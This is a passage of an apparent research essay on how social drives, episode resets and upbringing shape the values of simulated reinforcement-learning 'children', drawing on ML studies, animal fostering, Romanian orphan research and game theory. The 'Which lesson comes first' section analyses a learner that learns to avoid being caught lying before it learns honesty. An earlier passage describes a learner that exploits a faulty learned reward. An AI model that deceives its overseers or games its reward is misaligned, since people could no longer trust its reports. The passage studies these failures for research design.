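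The effects of early success can also last, which complicates the claim that people correct impressions that are too good. In the experiment reported in *Confidence Freeze* (2026), people who had unusually high early success became less responsive to runs of losses, and their odds of getting locked into a choice were 2.18 times those of the control group. The researchers interpret this as a temporary way of learning rather than a stable trait. The evidence is modest, with p-values of 0.022 for the main effect and 0.048 for the reduced response to losses. If the child responded the same way, it might stay loyal to a peer who was kind at first and then turned nasty.

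Other people can help undo a bad start. Rigoglioso (2005) reports Denrell's view that a person who has made a poor impression needs a second, third and fourth chance, and that firms could create those chances by bringing different groups together. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) reports that seeing what others chose reduced participants' bias against risky options. A majority still avoided those options, partly because social information affected fewer than a fifth of decisions.

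Resets can also give a disliked peer a second chance. If every episode begins with the child beside a randomly chosen companion, the child will keep meeting the peer it dislikes, and its opinion of that peer will improve. The researcher may conclude that the drive produces a forgiving child, when the change came from where the child was placed at the start of each episode. A test of the drive itself has to leave the child free to stay away from that peer.

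### Networks that stop learning

The way neural networks train can also give early experience a lasting influence. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents often overfit to their first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. In an extreme test, they let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience and updated its network 100,000 times on those steps. The robot still couldn't learn to run after hundreds of thousands of new steps. In another test, a fresh network learned well from data that an overtrained agent had collected, which showed that the agent's poor learning came from its network rather than its data.

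A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell apart two new kinds of image. The networks learned the early tasks well, but on the late ones they did only about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers. This problem affects new tasks, unlike catastrophic forgetting, which affects old ones.

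Both problems have partial remedies. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of the network and retrained them on stored experience. Dohare and colleagues continually reinitialised a small fraction of the least-used units. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hojoon Lee and colleagues (2025) later kept the network's weights and internal signals from growing, and their agents benefited from larger networks and more computation.

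These problems depend on how long the same weights have been training, so they can appear in episodic training as well as in a continuous childhood. A researcher who trains a thousand short-lived children, each from scratch, won't see them. The first remedy erases part of what the child has learned and then teaches it again from stored experience, usually in shuffled order, which could remove the effect of order that the researcher wants to measure.

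These studies tested images, games and simulated robots, and none measured the values acquired by a learner with a social drive. But the findings suggest a check for when a simulated child's preferences stop changing late in a long run. The researcher can give it a new task that has nothing to do with people. If it can't learn that either, its loyalty to an old friend may persist only because its network has lost the ability to learn.

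### When the caregiver leaves

When a caregiver leaves can determine whether a learner keeps what it was taught. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this with a learner that has to walk around three obstacles to reach a green square in a five-by-five grid. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 when the learner arrives. The square itself gives no reward, so without the caregiver the best policy is to stand still.

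The caregiver was present for 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each and then left. An ordinary reinforcement learner had learned what the caregiver wanted, but it kept learning after the caregiver left and soon stopped going to the square because walking there no longer brought a reward.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second learner an extra network, the "internalized social reward" model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. After the caregiver left, the learner used the predictions as its reward. In ten runs with different random starts, it kept reaching the square with no measurable drop in performance.

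The internal reward also helped the learner in new places. After training with one obstacle, the learner kept learning in grids with five, guided only by its internal reward. It did significantly better than a copy with frozen weights, and its results did not differ significantly from those of a learner that still had the caregiver. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached a goal behind a boulder. The learner moved the boulder out of the way and kept helping after the caregiver left.

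The result was worse when the internal model was trained on only one twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell, because it had found loops that scored highly under its faulty model. Its taste for social reward had not changed, but it came to pursue something the caregiver had never wanted.

This result, from episodic training, is the most direct evidence in this area that the stage at which an experience ends can change acquired values. The world restarted every 20 steps, but the learner kept its weights, so earlier episodes still affected it. Such episodes can therefore test how long a caregiver should stay. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did not test different orders, such as a period alone before the caregiver arrives. Their caregiver also only gives out numbers, so the learner could not remember being let down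 by it.

Byrnes proposes a related mechanism for compassion in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He thinks the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings mainly when those people are physically present, and pauses this learning when they are absent. Without the pause, we might stop caring about an absent friend, just as the child might stop caring about a peer crying in the next room. The ordinary learner in the grid had no such pause and forgot what it had learned.

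The same design can preserve a mistake. Byrnes discusses an innate reaction that can be triggered by its own prediction. If just thinking of a spider causes a jolt of fear, the jolt seems to confirm the prediction, and encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it. A child that had learned to fear a peer in this way could stay afraid even if the researcher kept bringing them together.

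### Which lesson comes first

Programmers might be able to give a learner with an approval drive good values by no longer updating its desires once it has discovered good ways of pleasing people, but before it discovers bad ones. Byrnes doubts that this will work for honesty. He expects a learner to pick up "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught annoys the other person straight away. Both lessons require the learner to model what the other person believes, so he doesn't see why honesty would be the simpler one. If he is right, the learner will acquire the wrong value first, and stopping early will preserve it.

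Episode length can make this worse. Suppose the child breaks a cup while alone, and the caregiver asks what happened. If the child admits it, the caregiver's reaction is −0.3. If the child blames the wind, the reaction is +0.2, but 200 steps later the caregiver finds out and reacts with −0.9.

As with the stolen toy, an episode of 100 steps ends before the scolding, so lying is worth +0.2. In a longer run, lying is still worth about +0.08 with a discount factor of 0.99, but about −0.54 with a discount factor of 0.999, which makes owning up better. Even then, the child will learn to lie from the immediate smile until it connects the late scolding with the earlier lie. If a researcher freezes its weights before it makes that connection, it will keep lying, though with more training it may learn to own up.

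A child who breaks a cup may learn to hide the pieces. Lying has bad consequences for the child only when somebody finds out, so longer experience may produce a more careful liar rather than an honest child. To tell which has happened, the researcher could sometimes let the child break a cup that nobody will ever find, ask about it, and see what the child does at several ages.

Byrnes thinks the values a learner locks in may depend on which ones it acquired first, on its training environment, and perhaps on the random numbers it started with. He calls this path dependence the "minor" peril of stopping updates early, since people can still make some guesses about what the learner will want. He worries more about how the learner will apply its concepts to situations unlike any it has seen. But path dependence is a serious difficulty for an experiment on a drive, because the same drive specification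 could produce an honest child in one run and a dishonest one in the next.

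## How lasting are the effects of early rearing in animals and children?

Lambs, monkeys and children have working social drives and grow up without resets. Researchers can compare individuals whose early surroundings differed sharply and check years later which effects remain. Some last into adulthood, while others disappear within a few months of a change in companions.

### Lambs raised by goats

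In cross-fostering, an experimenter gives a newborn to a mother from another family or species, which changes its upbringing but not its genes. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues did this with sheep and goats in *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998). According to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*, goats fostered 21 lambs and sheep fostered 18 kids. As adults, the males preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, and they still did after three years of living only with their own species. The females readapted to their own species.

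The group's longer paper, *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), makes the result for males more striking, because the animals grew up in mixed herds and had seen plenty of their own species. Even males with a companion of their own species preferred the foster mother's kind. Females switched to mating only with their own species within one to two years but kept some social interest in females of the foster species. The 1998 description of the mother's influence on females as "totally reversible" was therefore slightly too strong.

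The fostered animals played and groomed like their foster species, but their aggression, browsing, climbing and calls stayed typical of their genetic species. A researcher who measured only climbing would have concluded that fostering had no effect.

The fostered males still wanted company and mates, but their upbringing had changed which animals they wanted. Upbringing could influence an approval drive in the same way, since a learner has to find out whose approval counts. The simplified child in the simulated house can't show this effect, because its programmer fixed how much each companion matters to it.

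An older experiment had a different outcome. In *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, Price and Tomlinson (1979) separated 27 male lambs and 27 male goat kids from their mothers before they had suckled. They housed 15 lambs with 15 kids in mixed pairs, and the rest in pairs of the same species. At about eight months, they put each animal alone in a pasture with a pen of rams and a pen of male goats. Lambs from mixed pairs behaved like goats that had grown up with goats, and kids from mixed pairs behaved like sheep that had grown up with sheep.

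Price and Tomlinson then kept all the animals together for five weeks and separated them by species. When they repeated the test 34 to 90 days later, the animals from mixed pairs no longer differed from the controls. They concluded that roughly 60 to 90 days with its own species is enough to reverse an animal's preference.

Both experiments included males of the same two species, so sex can't explain why one preference lasted three years and the other about three months. The most obvious difference is that Kendrick's animals had a foster mother, while Price and Tomlinson's had only a peer. But the tests differed too, since Kendrick's group tested adults with possible mates, whereas Price and Tomlinson measured how long young males stood near other males. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so a special role for the mother is plausible but unproven.

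Price and Tomlinson also tested nine pairs together. In seven of them, the partners had preferred opposite pens when tested alone. Together, they stayed within three metres of each other 90 per cent of the time and chose different pens only about 6 per cent of the time. Each animal's tie to its partner outweighed its preference for a species, which individual tests could not have shown.

### Imprinting

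The best-known case of lasting early learning is filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow a particular object, normally its mother. In sexual imprinting, early experience can also affect which kind of animal a bird later courts. Price and Tomlinson summarise earlier work on chickens, ducks and geese, writing that these birds form their social and sexual preferences very early and that in most species the preferences stay fixed. Scientific American's *Newborns Can Bond to a "Mother" from a Different Species* describes much the same sexual confusion in Kendrick's sheep and goats as in birds.

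Imprinting is less permanent than people often assume, though. Chicks that have imprinted on one object in a laboratory can sometimes switch to another after enough time with it, and a grown goose no longer follows its mother. In Byrnes's sketch of the gosling, the predictor that recognises the mother stops changing when its learning window closes. If a programmer copied that design, a test would find a permanent attachment because the code ruled out any other result.

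### Monkeys that recovered from isolation

Isolating an infant is a harsher change than giving it a foster mother of another species. In experiments that Harry Harlow began around 1960, infant monkeys in total isolation could not see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* explains that many researchers had assumed an infant needed its mother only for food, and that Harlow wanted to show it also needed affection and company. Ethics rules would probably forbid the most extreme of these experiments today.

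Contact with younger monkeys reversed effects of early isolation that had looked permanent. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* describes how Suomi and Harlow introduced four male rhesus monkeys that had spent six months in isolation to younger females that had grown up normally. After six months together, the males' social behaviour resembled that of the controls, and they had stopped making the repetitive, purposeless movements typical of isolated monkeys. Novak and Harlow later got similar results with monkeys isolated for a year.

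Four monkeys are a very small sample, but they show that an animal that could still recover may keep a deficit because it never meets the right companion. A researcher who raises a simulated child in isolation, moves it to an ordinary household and sees no improvement should try other companions before calling the damage irreversible.

Evidence from chimpanzees provides more tentative support. *Early Trauma Leaves No Social Signature in Sanctuary-Housed Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* describes orphans that live in family groups in large forested enclosures, and attributes their social recovery to this setting. The orphans' exact ages when they lost their mothers are unknown, so some may already have passed the age at which the loss does the most harm.

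### Children who left Romanian institutions

Two studies of Romanian children provide the strongest human evidence. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines almost twenty years of its results. The researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months, whose parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. They drew slips from a hat to assign 68 to foster care and 68 to care as usual. Bucharest had hardly any foster families, so the team recruited 56 and encouraged the foster parents to commit emotionally to the child.

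The team assessed the children six times between the ages of 30 months and 16–18 years. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between children assigned to foster care and those assigned to care as usual.

| Outcome | Foster care compared with care as usual |
|---|---|
| Reactive attachment disorder (rarely seeking or accepting comfort) | 0.61 lower |
| IQ | 0.39 higher |
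| Disinhibited social engagement (being too familiar with strangers) | 0.35 lower |
| Physical growth | 0.28 higher |
| Anxiety, low mood and similar problems | 0.22 lower |
| Aggression, defiance and similar problems | 0.15 lower (not significant) |
| Brain activity in the alpha band | 0.06 higher (not significant) |
| Symptoms of ADHD | 0.05 lower (not significant) |

Most of these gaps stayed about the same size as the children grew up. The main exception was aggression and defiance, where the groups hardly differed when young but did differ in adolescence. A study that stopped at age four would have missed that benefit.

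The comparison probably understates the harm of staying in an institution, because the researchers analyzed each child in their original group even though all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had moved to families by age 18. On the other hand, many of the ratings came from caregivers, and foster parents may describe their children more kindly than institution staff do. The team also rescaled the scores at each age, so the figures show a lasting gap between the groups but not how far any one child recovered.

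Within the foster group, children who moved earlier did better on IQ, growth and brain activity taken together. That advantage shrank as they got older, and by 16 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that children placed before 24 months were more likely to form secure attachments in early childhood than those placed later. These comparisons are weaker than the main one because children were randomly assigned to foster care, but their age at placement was not randomly assigned.

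The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children who moved much further, from Romania to adoptive families in Britain after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime. Most came from institutions with too little food, very poor hygiene and almost no individual care. In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) compared 165 Romanian adoptees with 52 children adopted within the UK who had not suffered deprivation. They split the Romanian group into 67 children who had spent less than six months in an institution, including 21 who had come straight from their homes, and 98 who had spent longer, in some cases up to 43 months.

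The children with less than six months of deprivation were much like the British adoptees at most ages. Those deprived for longer had higher rates of autism symptoms, inattention and overactivity, and excessive familiarity with strangers, through to ages 22 to 25. Between the ages of 15 and 23, 43 per cent of them used mental health services, against under 10 per cent of the British adoptees. Almost all had spent the years since their deprivation in stable, supportive families, and only one adoption had broken down.

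Other problems changed with age. At six, far more children in the long-deprivation group had an IQ below 80, but by adulthood the group's rate was normal. Rates of emotional problems were almost the same in the groups at six, but by adulthood they were three to four times higher in the long-deprivation group. About a fifth of that group had none of the measured problems at any age.

The adoptees were not assigned at random, but there is less reason than usual to worry that families picked out the healthiest children early. *Do natural experiments have an important future* points out that the children entered the institutions very young and that virtually none left before the regime fell. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues add that many children died of infections there. Those who survived longest may have been unusually resilient, which would make the measured harm too small.

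Later help may also matter. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) links therapy and special schooling before age 11 to improvement afterwards, although the problems persist overall. The link is hard to interpret because the children with the most autism symptoms at 11 had received more help and had more room to improve.

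### Is there a sensitive period?

The six-month threshold might mark the end of a sensitive period, a stage when an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would later. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* distinguishes a sensitive period from a critical period, when the lack of an experience leads to permanent loss of a function.

The adoptee study can't settle the matter because nearly all the children entered an institution soon after birth. A child who left at 24 months had therefore both suffered longer and missed more of early childhood than one who left at five months. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge that timing and duration overlapped too much for them to examine sensitive periods in detail.

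There is also some evidence against a fixed age. *The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory* describes the view that the point at which risk jumps depends on how bad conditions are, and is around 6 months for Romanian children and 18 months for Russian ones. If so, the amount of deprivation matters as well as the child's age.

A simulation could easily separate the effects of the timing and duration of a caregiver's absence. A researcher could remove the caregiver for 50,000 steps at the start of one simulated child's life, for 50,000 steps in the middle of another's, and for 100,000 steps at the start of a third's. Comparing the first two children would isolate the effect of timing, and comparing the first and third would isolate the effect of duration. If the early absence did more harm than the later one of the same length, that would be evidence of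 a sensitive period in that learner. This might simply result from a learning rate that falls with age, so it wouldn't show that human children have the same sensitive period.

### Why twin studies find small effects of the home

Twin research seems to contradict all this. Identical twins share all their genes and non-identical twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. In the simplest model, h is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, and c is the share that comes from whatever makes children in one home alike. The correlations between twins are then:

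identical twins = h + c

non-identical twins = h/2 + c

If identical twins correlate at 0.60 and non-identical twins at 0.40, genes account for 0.40 of the variation and the shared home for 0.20. If non-identical twins instead correlate at 0.30, half the figure for identical twins, genes account for 0.60 of the variation and the shared home for none of it.

*Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. It covered 17,804 traits and more than 14.5 million twin pairs, some of which appeared in several studies. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Nature or Nurture?*, the results for 69 per cent of the traits were consistent with twins being alike only because of their genes, and the data did not support a large role for the shared home. In CTG's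 *Polderman & Posthuma publish largest twin study ever*, Posthuma, a co-author, put average heritability at 49 per cent and described the other 51 per cent as environment. That 51 per cent also includes measurement error and luck, and it can include parenting if a parent treats two children differently.

These estimates depend on the method. *Heritability of personality*, another meta-analysis, found an average heritability of 0.47 in twin studies but only 0.22 in family and adoption studies. One possible reason is that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. If that alone raised identical twins' correlation by 0.10, the formulas would overstate the effect of genes by 0.20 and understate the effect of the home by 0.10. The average also covers thousands of unrelated traits, so it is weak evidence about compassion. Turkheimer (2015), in *The Heritability of Everything*,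 was amazed that anyone had combined so many studies but was ambivalent about the paper.

Even if the twin estimates are exactly right, they are compatible with the Romanian results. A twin study measures how much of the variation in its sample comes from differences between homes. Nearly all of those homes contain someone who feeds the children, talks to them and knows them. The deprivation studies show what happens to children who lack such a person.

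Suppose institutional rearing lowers a trait by two standard deviations, a very large effect. If one child in a hundred grows up in an institution, the difference between institutions and families accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation among all children. If half of them do, it accounts for 50 per cent, even though the harm to each institutionalized child is the same.

Heritability is even less informative about a simulated test. If every learner starts with the same drive specification and the same network, heritability is zero by design because all the learners have the same "genes". Their differences come from experience and chance, as they did for the artificial fish that shared a tank but had different preferences.

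### When carers keep changing

An institution with rotating staff is the closest natural equivalent of a childhood in which companions keep forgetting the learner. The child's life and memories continue, but each new carer knows nothing of what the child did with the last one. A researcher would get a similar effect in the simulated house by erasing only the companions' memory of the child.

The British nurseries that the psychologist Barbara Tizard studied are a better test of how a lack of lasting relationships affects children than Romanian institutions, where children also lacked so much else. The TCJ's *Adoption*, a summary of Tizard's book, describes generous staffing and good surroundings but poor continuity. Student nurses stayed for three years but often moved from group to group, and most nurseries discouraged personal relationships.

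Simply Psychology's *Hodges and Tizard (1989)* covers the follow-up of 65 of these children to age 16. Those who were adopted mostly formed close attachments to their new parents. As teenagers, though, those who had been in the nurseries still had more difficulty with peers. So a series of brief relationships did not take away the ability to attach to a parent, but it may have had a lasting effect on friendship. The children were not assigned to nurseries at random, so differences in their families may explain part of the result.

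The Bucharest trial also bears on continuity because some foster placements ended early. By the last assessment, 37 of the 65 foster children with follow-up data had left their original foster family. In early and middle childhood, the children who had stayed did not clearly differ from those who had left. In adolescence, those who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity, and 0.25 lower on psychiatric symptoms. The two groups had looked similar at the start of the trial, but difficult children may be more likely to lose a placement, so the move may not have caused the whole difference.

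Attempts to improve institutions from within tend to change several things at once. *Improving care quality and preventing maltreatment in institutional care* cites a St Petersburg study that combined staff training with structural changes and found benefits up to six years later. *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* reviews programmes that gave each group fewer caregivers and each child more consistent care from one of them. Such programmes can't show how much of any benefit came from continuity and how much from adults having better training and more time.

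Staff turnover also differs from a simulated reset. A child can see that a new nurse is a stranger, but a reset caregiver looks exactly like the one who knew the child before. Children remember the carers who left and may learn not to rely on the next one. A simulated child that loses its short-term memory at every reset could learn this only slowly, through changes to its weights, if at all. Nurses also stay for days or months, whereas episodes can end after a hundred steps, before the child has formed a relationship.

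### What a simulated upbringing needs

The strongest evidence is that children need a caregiver who responds to them as individuals. It comes mainly from the Bucharest trial, where the largest effect was on attachment. The evidence that children also need the same caregiver for years is weaker because it comes from non-randomised comparisons. A cautious designer would include a lasting caregiver in at least some runs and compare those learners with a group that lacks one.

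The child also needs peers, and its social drive must let it learn whom to care about. Cross-fostering had its strongest effects on the choice of companions and mates, and many of the Romanian adoptees were too friendly with strangers well into adulthood. A drive with fixed weights for each companion could produce neither result, so a researcher who used one might wrongly conclude that upbringing hardly matters.

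The run has to continue well past the early period, with measurements at several ages. A single test at age six would have made the adoptees' low IQ look permanent and missed most of their emotional problems. The run should also include a real change of companions late on, as when Kendrick's group moved grown sheep and goats into herds of their own species. Without that change, we can't tell whether the learner would keep a value anywhere or keeps it only because of its surroundings.

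The layout of the house, the choice of toys and moderate differences in the caregiver's warmth can probably vary without much effect on average, if simulated learners are like children in this respect. They may not be, because human development evolved over a long time to be robust to ordinary differences between homes, and a neural network with an approval drive did not. A researcher can check by running the same drive in twenty ordinary households that differ in these ways. If the learners turn out alike, later runs can use one household. That result would not justify erasing the caregiver's memory every night, because all twenty learners would have had a caregiver who remembered them.

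## Can relationships be tested when partners keep starting over?

If a caregiver forgot the child every night, the child would have little reason to care how its behaviour today affects its welcome tomorrow, even though the caregiver could still feed, comfort and scold it. In a lasting relationship, companions remember how the child has treated them, both sides expect to meet again, and other people may hear about what happened. A reset can remove any of these. The expectation of meeting again is the easiest to quantify, because game theorists have a standard model for it.

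### How often friends have to meet

Suppose the child and the younger peer meet from time to time, and at each meeting both decide at the same moment whether to share their toys or grab the other's. If both share, each gets 3 points. If both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, the grabber gets 5 and the sharer gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because grabbing earns more points whatever the other child does, yet both children get more if they both share than if they both grab. Game theorists call the payoffs T for temptation (5), R for the reward of cooperating (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0).

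Suppose also that the peer shares until the child grabs once, and from then on always grabs. Let δ be the probability that the relationship survives until the next meeting. A child that always shares can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A child that grabs now gets T once and P at every later meeting:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Sharing is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this into R ≥ T − δ(T − P), or

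δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, so the friendship needs at least an even chance of lasting until the next meeting.

Suppose each step now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a reset that wipes the two children's memory of each other, with no other discounting. If they meet every 500 steps, δ is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, and they can keep sharing. If they meet every 1,000 steps, δ is about 0.37 and they can't. The longest gap between meetings that still allows sharing is 692 steps. The drive is the same in both cases, but a researcher who saw only the second might conclude that it produces selfish children. Letting the children start afresh after each reset doesn't help, because a child that grabbed gets the same fresh start as a child that shared.

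Above the threshold, sharing can last, but so can constant grabbing. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. By their seventh game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round when δ was above the threshold, compared with 14 per cent when it was below. Above a stricter threshold, sharing is the better choice even if the other player is as likely to always grab as to share until betrayed. For the toy game this stricter threshold is 0.6, so the pair that meets every 500 steps only just passes.

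The formula treats a chance of a reset as equivalent to an ordinary discount factor, but people may respond to the two differently. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that participants defected more when they expected a longer interaction, even at the same discount rate.

Participants in the pooled data knew the chance of another round from the start, but at first it made little difference to them. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising this chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first game and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. This is encouraging for episodic training, because each game started afresh but the players kept what they had learned, much as a learner usually keeps its weights between episodes. So a learner might discover the value of lasting relationships from many short ones, provided each episode allows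 several meetings.

### What an approval drive changes

An approval drive changes the payoffs. Suppose the younger peer is delighted (+1) when the child shares and furious (−1) when it grabs, and that one unit of approval is worth one point. If the child's drive gives the peer's feelings a weight of 0.4, R rises to 3.4, T falls to 4.6 and P falls to 0.6. The threshold becomes 1.2/4, or 0.3, so the pair that meets every 1,000 steps can now stay friends.

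The threshold falls to 0.1 with the older peer, whose weight is 0.8, and to zero with the caregiver, whose weight is 1.0. At zero, sharing is as rewarding as grabbing even if the child and caregiver will never meet again. A one-meeting episode with the caregiver can therefore show that the drive is strong, but not whether the child would be loyal to someone whose approval matters less to it than a toy.

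These thresholds assume that the peer reacts immediately. If the peer learns what the child did only at their next meeting, a reset may come before it can smile or frown. The threshold is then 2/(4 + 2 × 0.4), or about 0.42, and the pair that meets every 1,000 steps falls short again. The same approval drive can therefore pass or fail depending on how quickly companions notice what the child did. The result also depends on the exchange rate between approval and toys, which is arbitrary here.

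### When the child knows which meeting is the last

So far, neither child has known which meeting would be the last. Suppose instead that every episode contains exactly ten meetings and the children can count. At the tenth, nothing they do can affect a later meeting, so two self-interested children both grab. Since they will grab at the tenth meeting whatever happens at the ninth, they have no reason to share at the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, so they grab from the first one on, even if there is no risk of a reset before the tenth.

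In experiments with fixed-length games, people often cooperate early and stop near the end, a pattern Dal Bó and Fréchette call a hallmark of these games. They cite prisoner's dilemma and trust experiments in which people cooperated more when the ending was random than when it was fixed, although the expected length was the same. In one public-goods experiment, where players contribute to a common pot, overall contributions showed no such difference, but they dropped more sharply when players knew which round was last.

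A learner could discover the same thing by trial and error if it can see a clock or has enough memory to count. The younger peer's approval wouldn't prevent this, since at the last meeting grabbing is still worth 4.6 and sharing only 3.4. A researcher can avoid the problem by ending episodes at random and hiding the clock. Otherwise, a child that starts grabbing near step 500 may only have learned that its episodes end there.

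### When other people hear about it

Reputation can support good behaviour where no single friendship could. Suppose the child meets each of its three companions every 1,000 steps, at evenly spaced times. Each relationship has a δ of only 0.37. But if the companions tell each other about every grab, and all of them stop sharing with a child who grabs, δ depends on the time until the child next meets any of them. That is about 333 steps, so δ is about 0.72 and the child does better by sharing, even without an approval drive.

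In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A reset that erases the companions' memory of the child changes what they know, even if it changes nothing else.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared lasting partners with reputation, using language models as the players. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They rescaled the payoffs so that players get 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

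| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single encounter | 0.07 |
| The same partner throughout | 0.59 |
| New partners, with a record of each one's recent behaviour | 0.32 |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their earlier partners | 0.23 |

For these agents, at least, knowing a stranger's reputation helped, but much less than keeping the same partner. A more detailed record of the stranger's behaviour made things worse.

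When people kept the same partner throughout, cooperation differed little whether the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This is consistent with the formula, because the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 put the threshold at 0.5, below all three values. When partners changed, a lower chance of another round went with more cooperation, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

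Language models have already learned from human writing what a bad reputation is. The child in the simulated house would have to learn it by grabbing something from one companion, being treated coldly by another before the next reset, and connecting the two events.

### A simulated infant and its caregiver

Attachment theory holds that infants learn from experience whether they can rely on a caregiver for comfort. Psychologists classify infants by how they respond to a brief separation. A securely attached infant gets upset but calms down when the caregiver returns. An avoidant infant may show no distress, and an anxious-resistant infant is hard to comfort.

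A group at Stanford built a small model of how such patterns might arise. Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, in *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*, put a simulated infant on a line of ten cells, with the caregiver fixed at one end. The infant can move left, move right or stay put. Cells further from the caregiver give larger rewards for exploring but also have more hazards, which make the infant distressed. Distress brings a penalty that grows for up to 30 steps. At each step a distressed infant has some chance of calming down by itself, from 0.02 to 0.2 depending on its temperament. It can also go back to the caregiver, who follows one of three policies:

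- The comforting caregiver always comforts the infant.
- The punishing caregiver always punishes it.
- The inconsistent caregiver comforts it 10 per cent of the time and otherwise ignores it.

Zhou and colleagues trained the infant by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and ran every combination of caregiver and temperament ten times. Among infants that were slow to calm down alone, those with a comforting caregiver explored freely and came back when distressed, like securely attached children. Those with an inconsistent caregiver behaved similarly but had to spend longer beside it before they got any comfort, which Zhou and colleagues compare to anxious attachment. Those with a punishing caregiver stayed away from it when distressed, and explored cautiously because nobody would comfort them if they met a hazard. Infants that calmed down quickly alone explored far from the caregiver,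 whatever its policy.

These patterns depend on the simulation's settings. In an earlier manuscript, *Simulating Infant's Decision Tradeoffs Between Attachment and Exploration Using Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024), Zhou, Doyle and colleagues used an inconsistent caregiver who gave comfort half the time. Infants with that caregiver behaved like secure ones, and no anxious pattern appeared. The later version changed the rewards and hazards as well as the caregiver, so we can't tell which change produced the anxious pattern.

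Social drives can also be hard to infer from behaviour in the model. When Zhou and colleagues changed how much the infant cared about social rewards relative to other rewards, its average position hardly changed. Different combinations of caregiver and temperament could also lead to similar behaviour. An infant that returns to its caregiver may want comfort, or may only want to end its distress so that it can explore again. To find out which, a researcher could add a cushion that ends distress without giving any social reward, and see where the infant goes.

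Each infant trained for 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, a total of 5 million steps. Zhou and colleagues chose this length because behaviour had settled by then in preliminary runs, so a shorter history might be enough. Each reset returned the infant to the caregiver's side in a happy mood but did not change its learned values. The caregiver followed a fixed policy and had no memory that a reset could erase.

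If a caregiver remembers nothing after a reset, replacing it with another that has the same policy would make no difference. A new nurse in an institution, by contrast, has to get to know the child. To test forgiveness or grudges, a researcher has to give the caregiver a memory that persists across resets.

### How long a friendship takes

Research on people gives a rough idea of how long that memory would have to last. Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, surveyed 355 adults who had recently moved and followed 112 first-year students as they made friends. *How to make friends?* (University of Kansas, 2018) reports his estimate that a casual friendship takes 40 to 60 hours together, a friendship 80 to 100 hours, and a good friendship more than 200.

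If one simulation step stands for one second, 50 hours is 180,000 steps and 200 hours is 720,000. A child that spends a tenth of its time with a given peer would need 7.2 million steps to make a good friend. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a reset at each step, the average time between resets is about 17 minutes.

The estimates vary a lot. Simply Psychology's *How many hours does it take to make a friend?* reports that adults in one study needed about 219 hours to reach the closest stage, while students in the other needed only 119. The adults were estimating from memory, possibly long after the friendship had formed, so their figure may be too high. Both studies also covered only relationships that lasted. Hours spent together at work or in class predicted less closeness, so just keeping two simulated children in the same room may not make them friends.

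Simulated children could also need far less time than people to form a relationship, since two of them can share or grab at every step if the program allows it. A researcher can measure how much time they need by letting the child spend different amounts of time with a peer, then offering it a choice between that peer and a stranger who behaves identically. When extra time together stops changing how the child treats the two, the episode is probably long enough for this kind of attachment, though it may still be too short for a betrayal and a reconciliation.

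### Giving the learner an invented past

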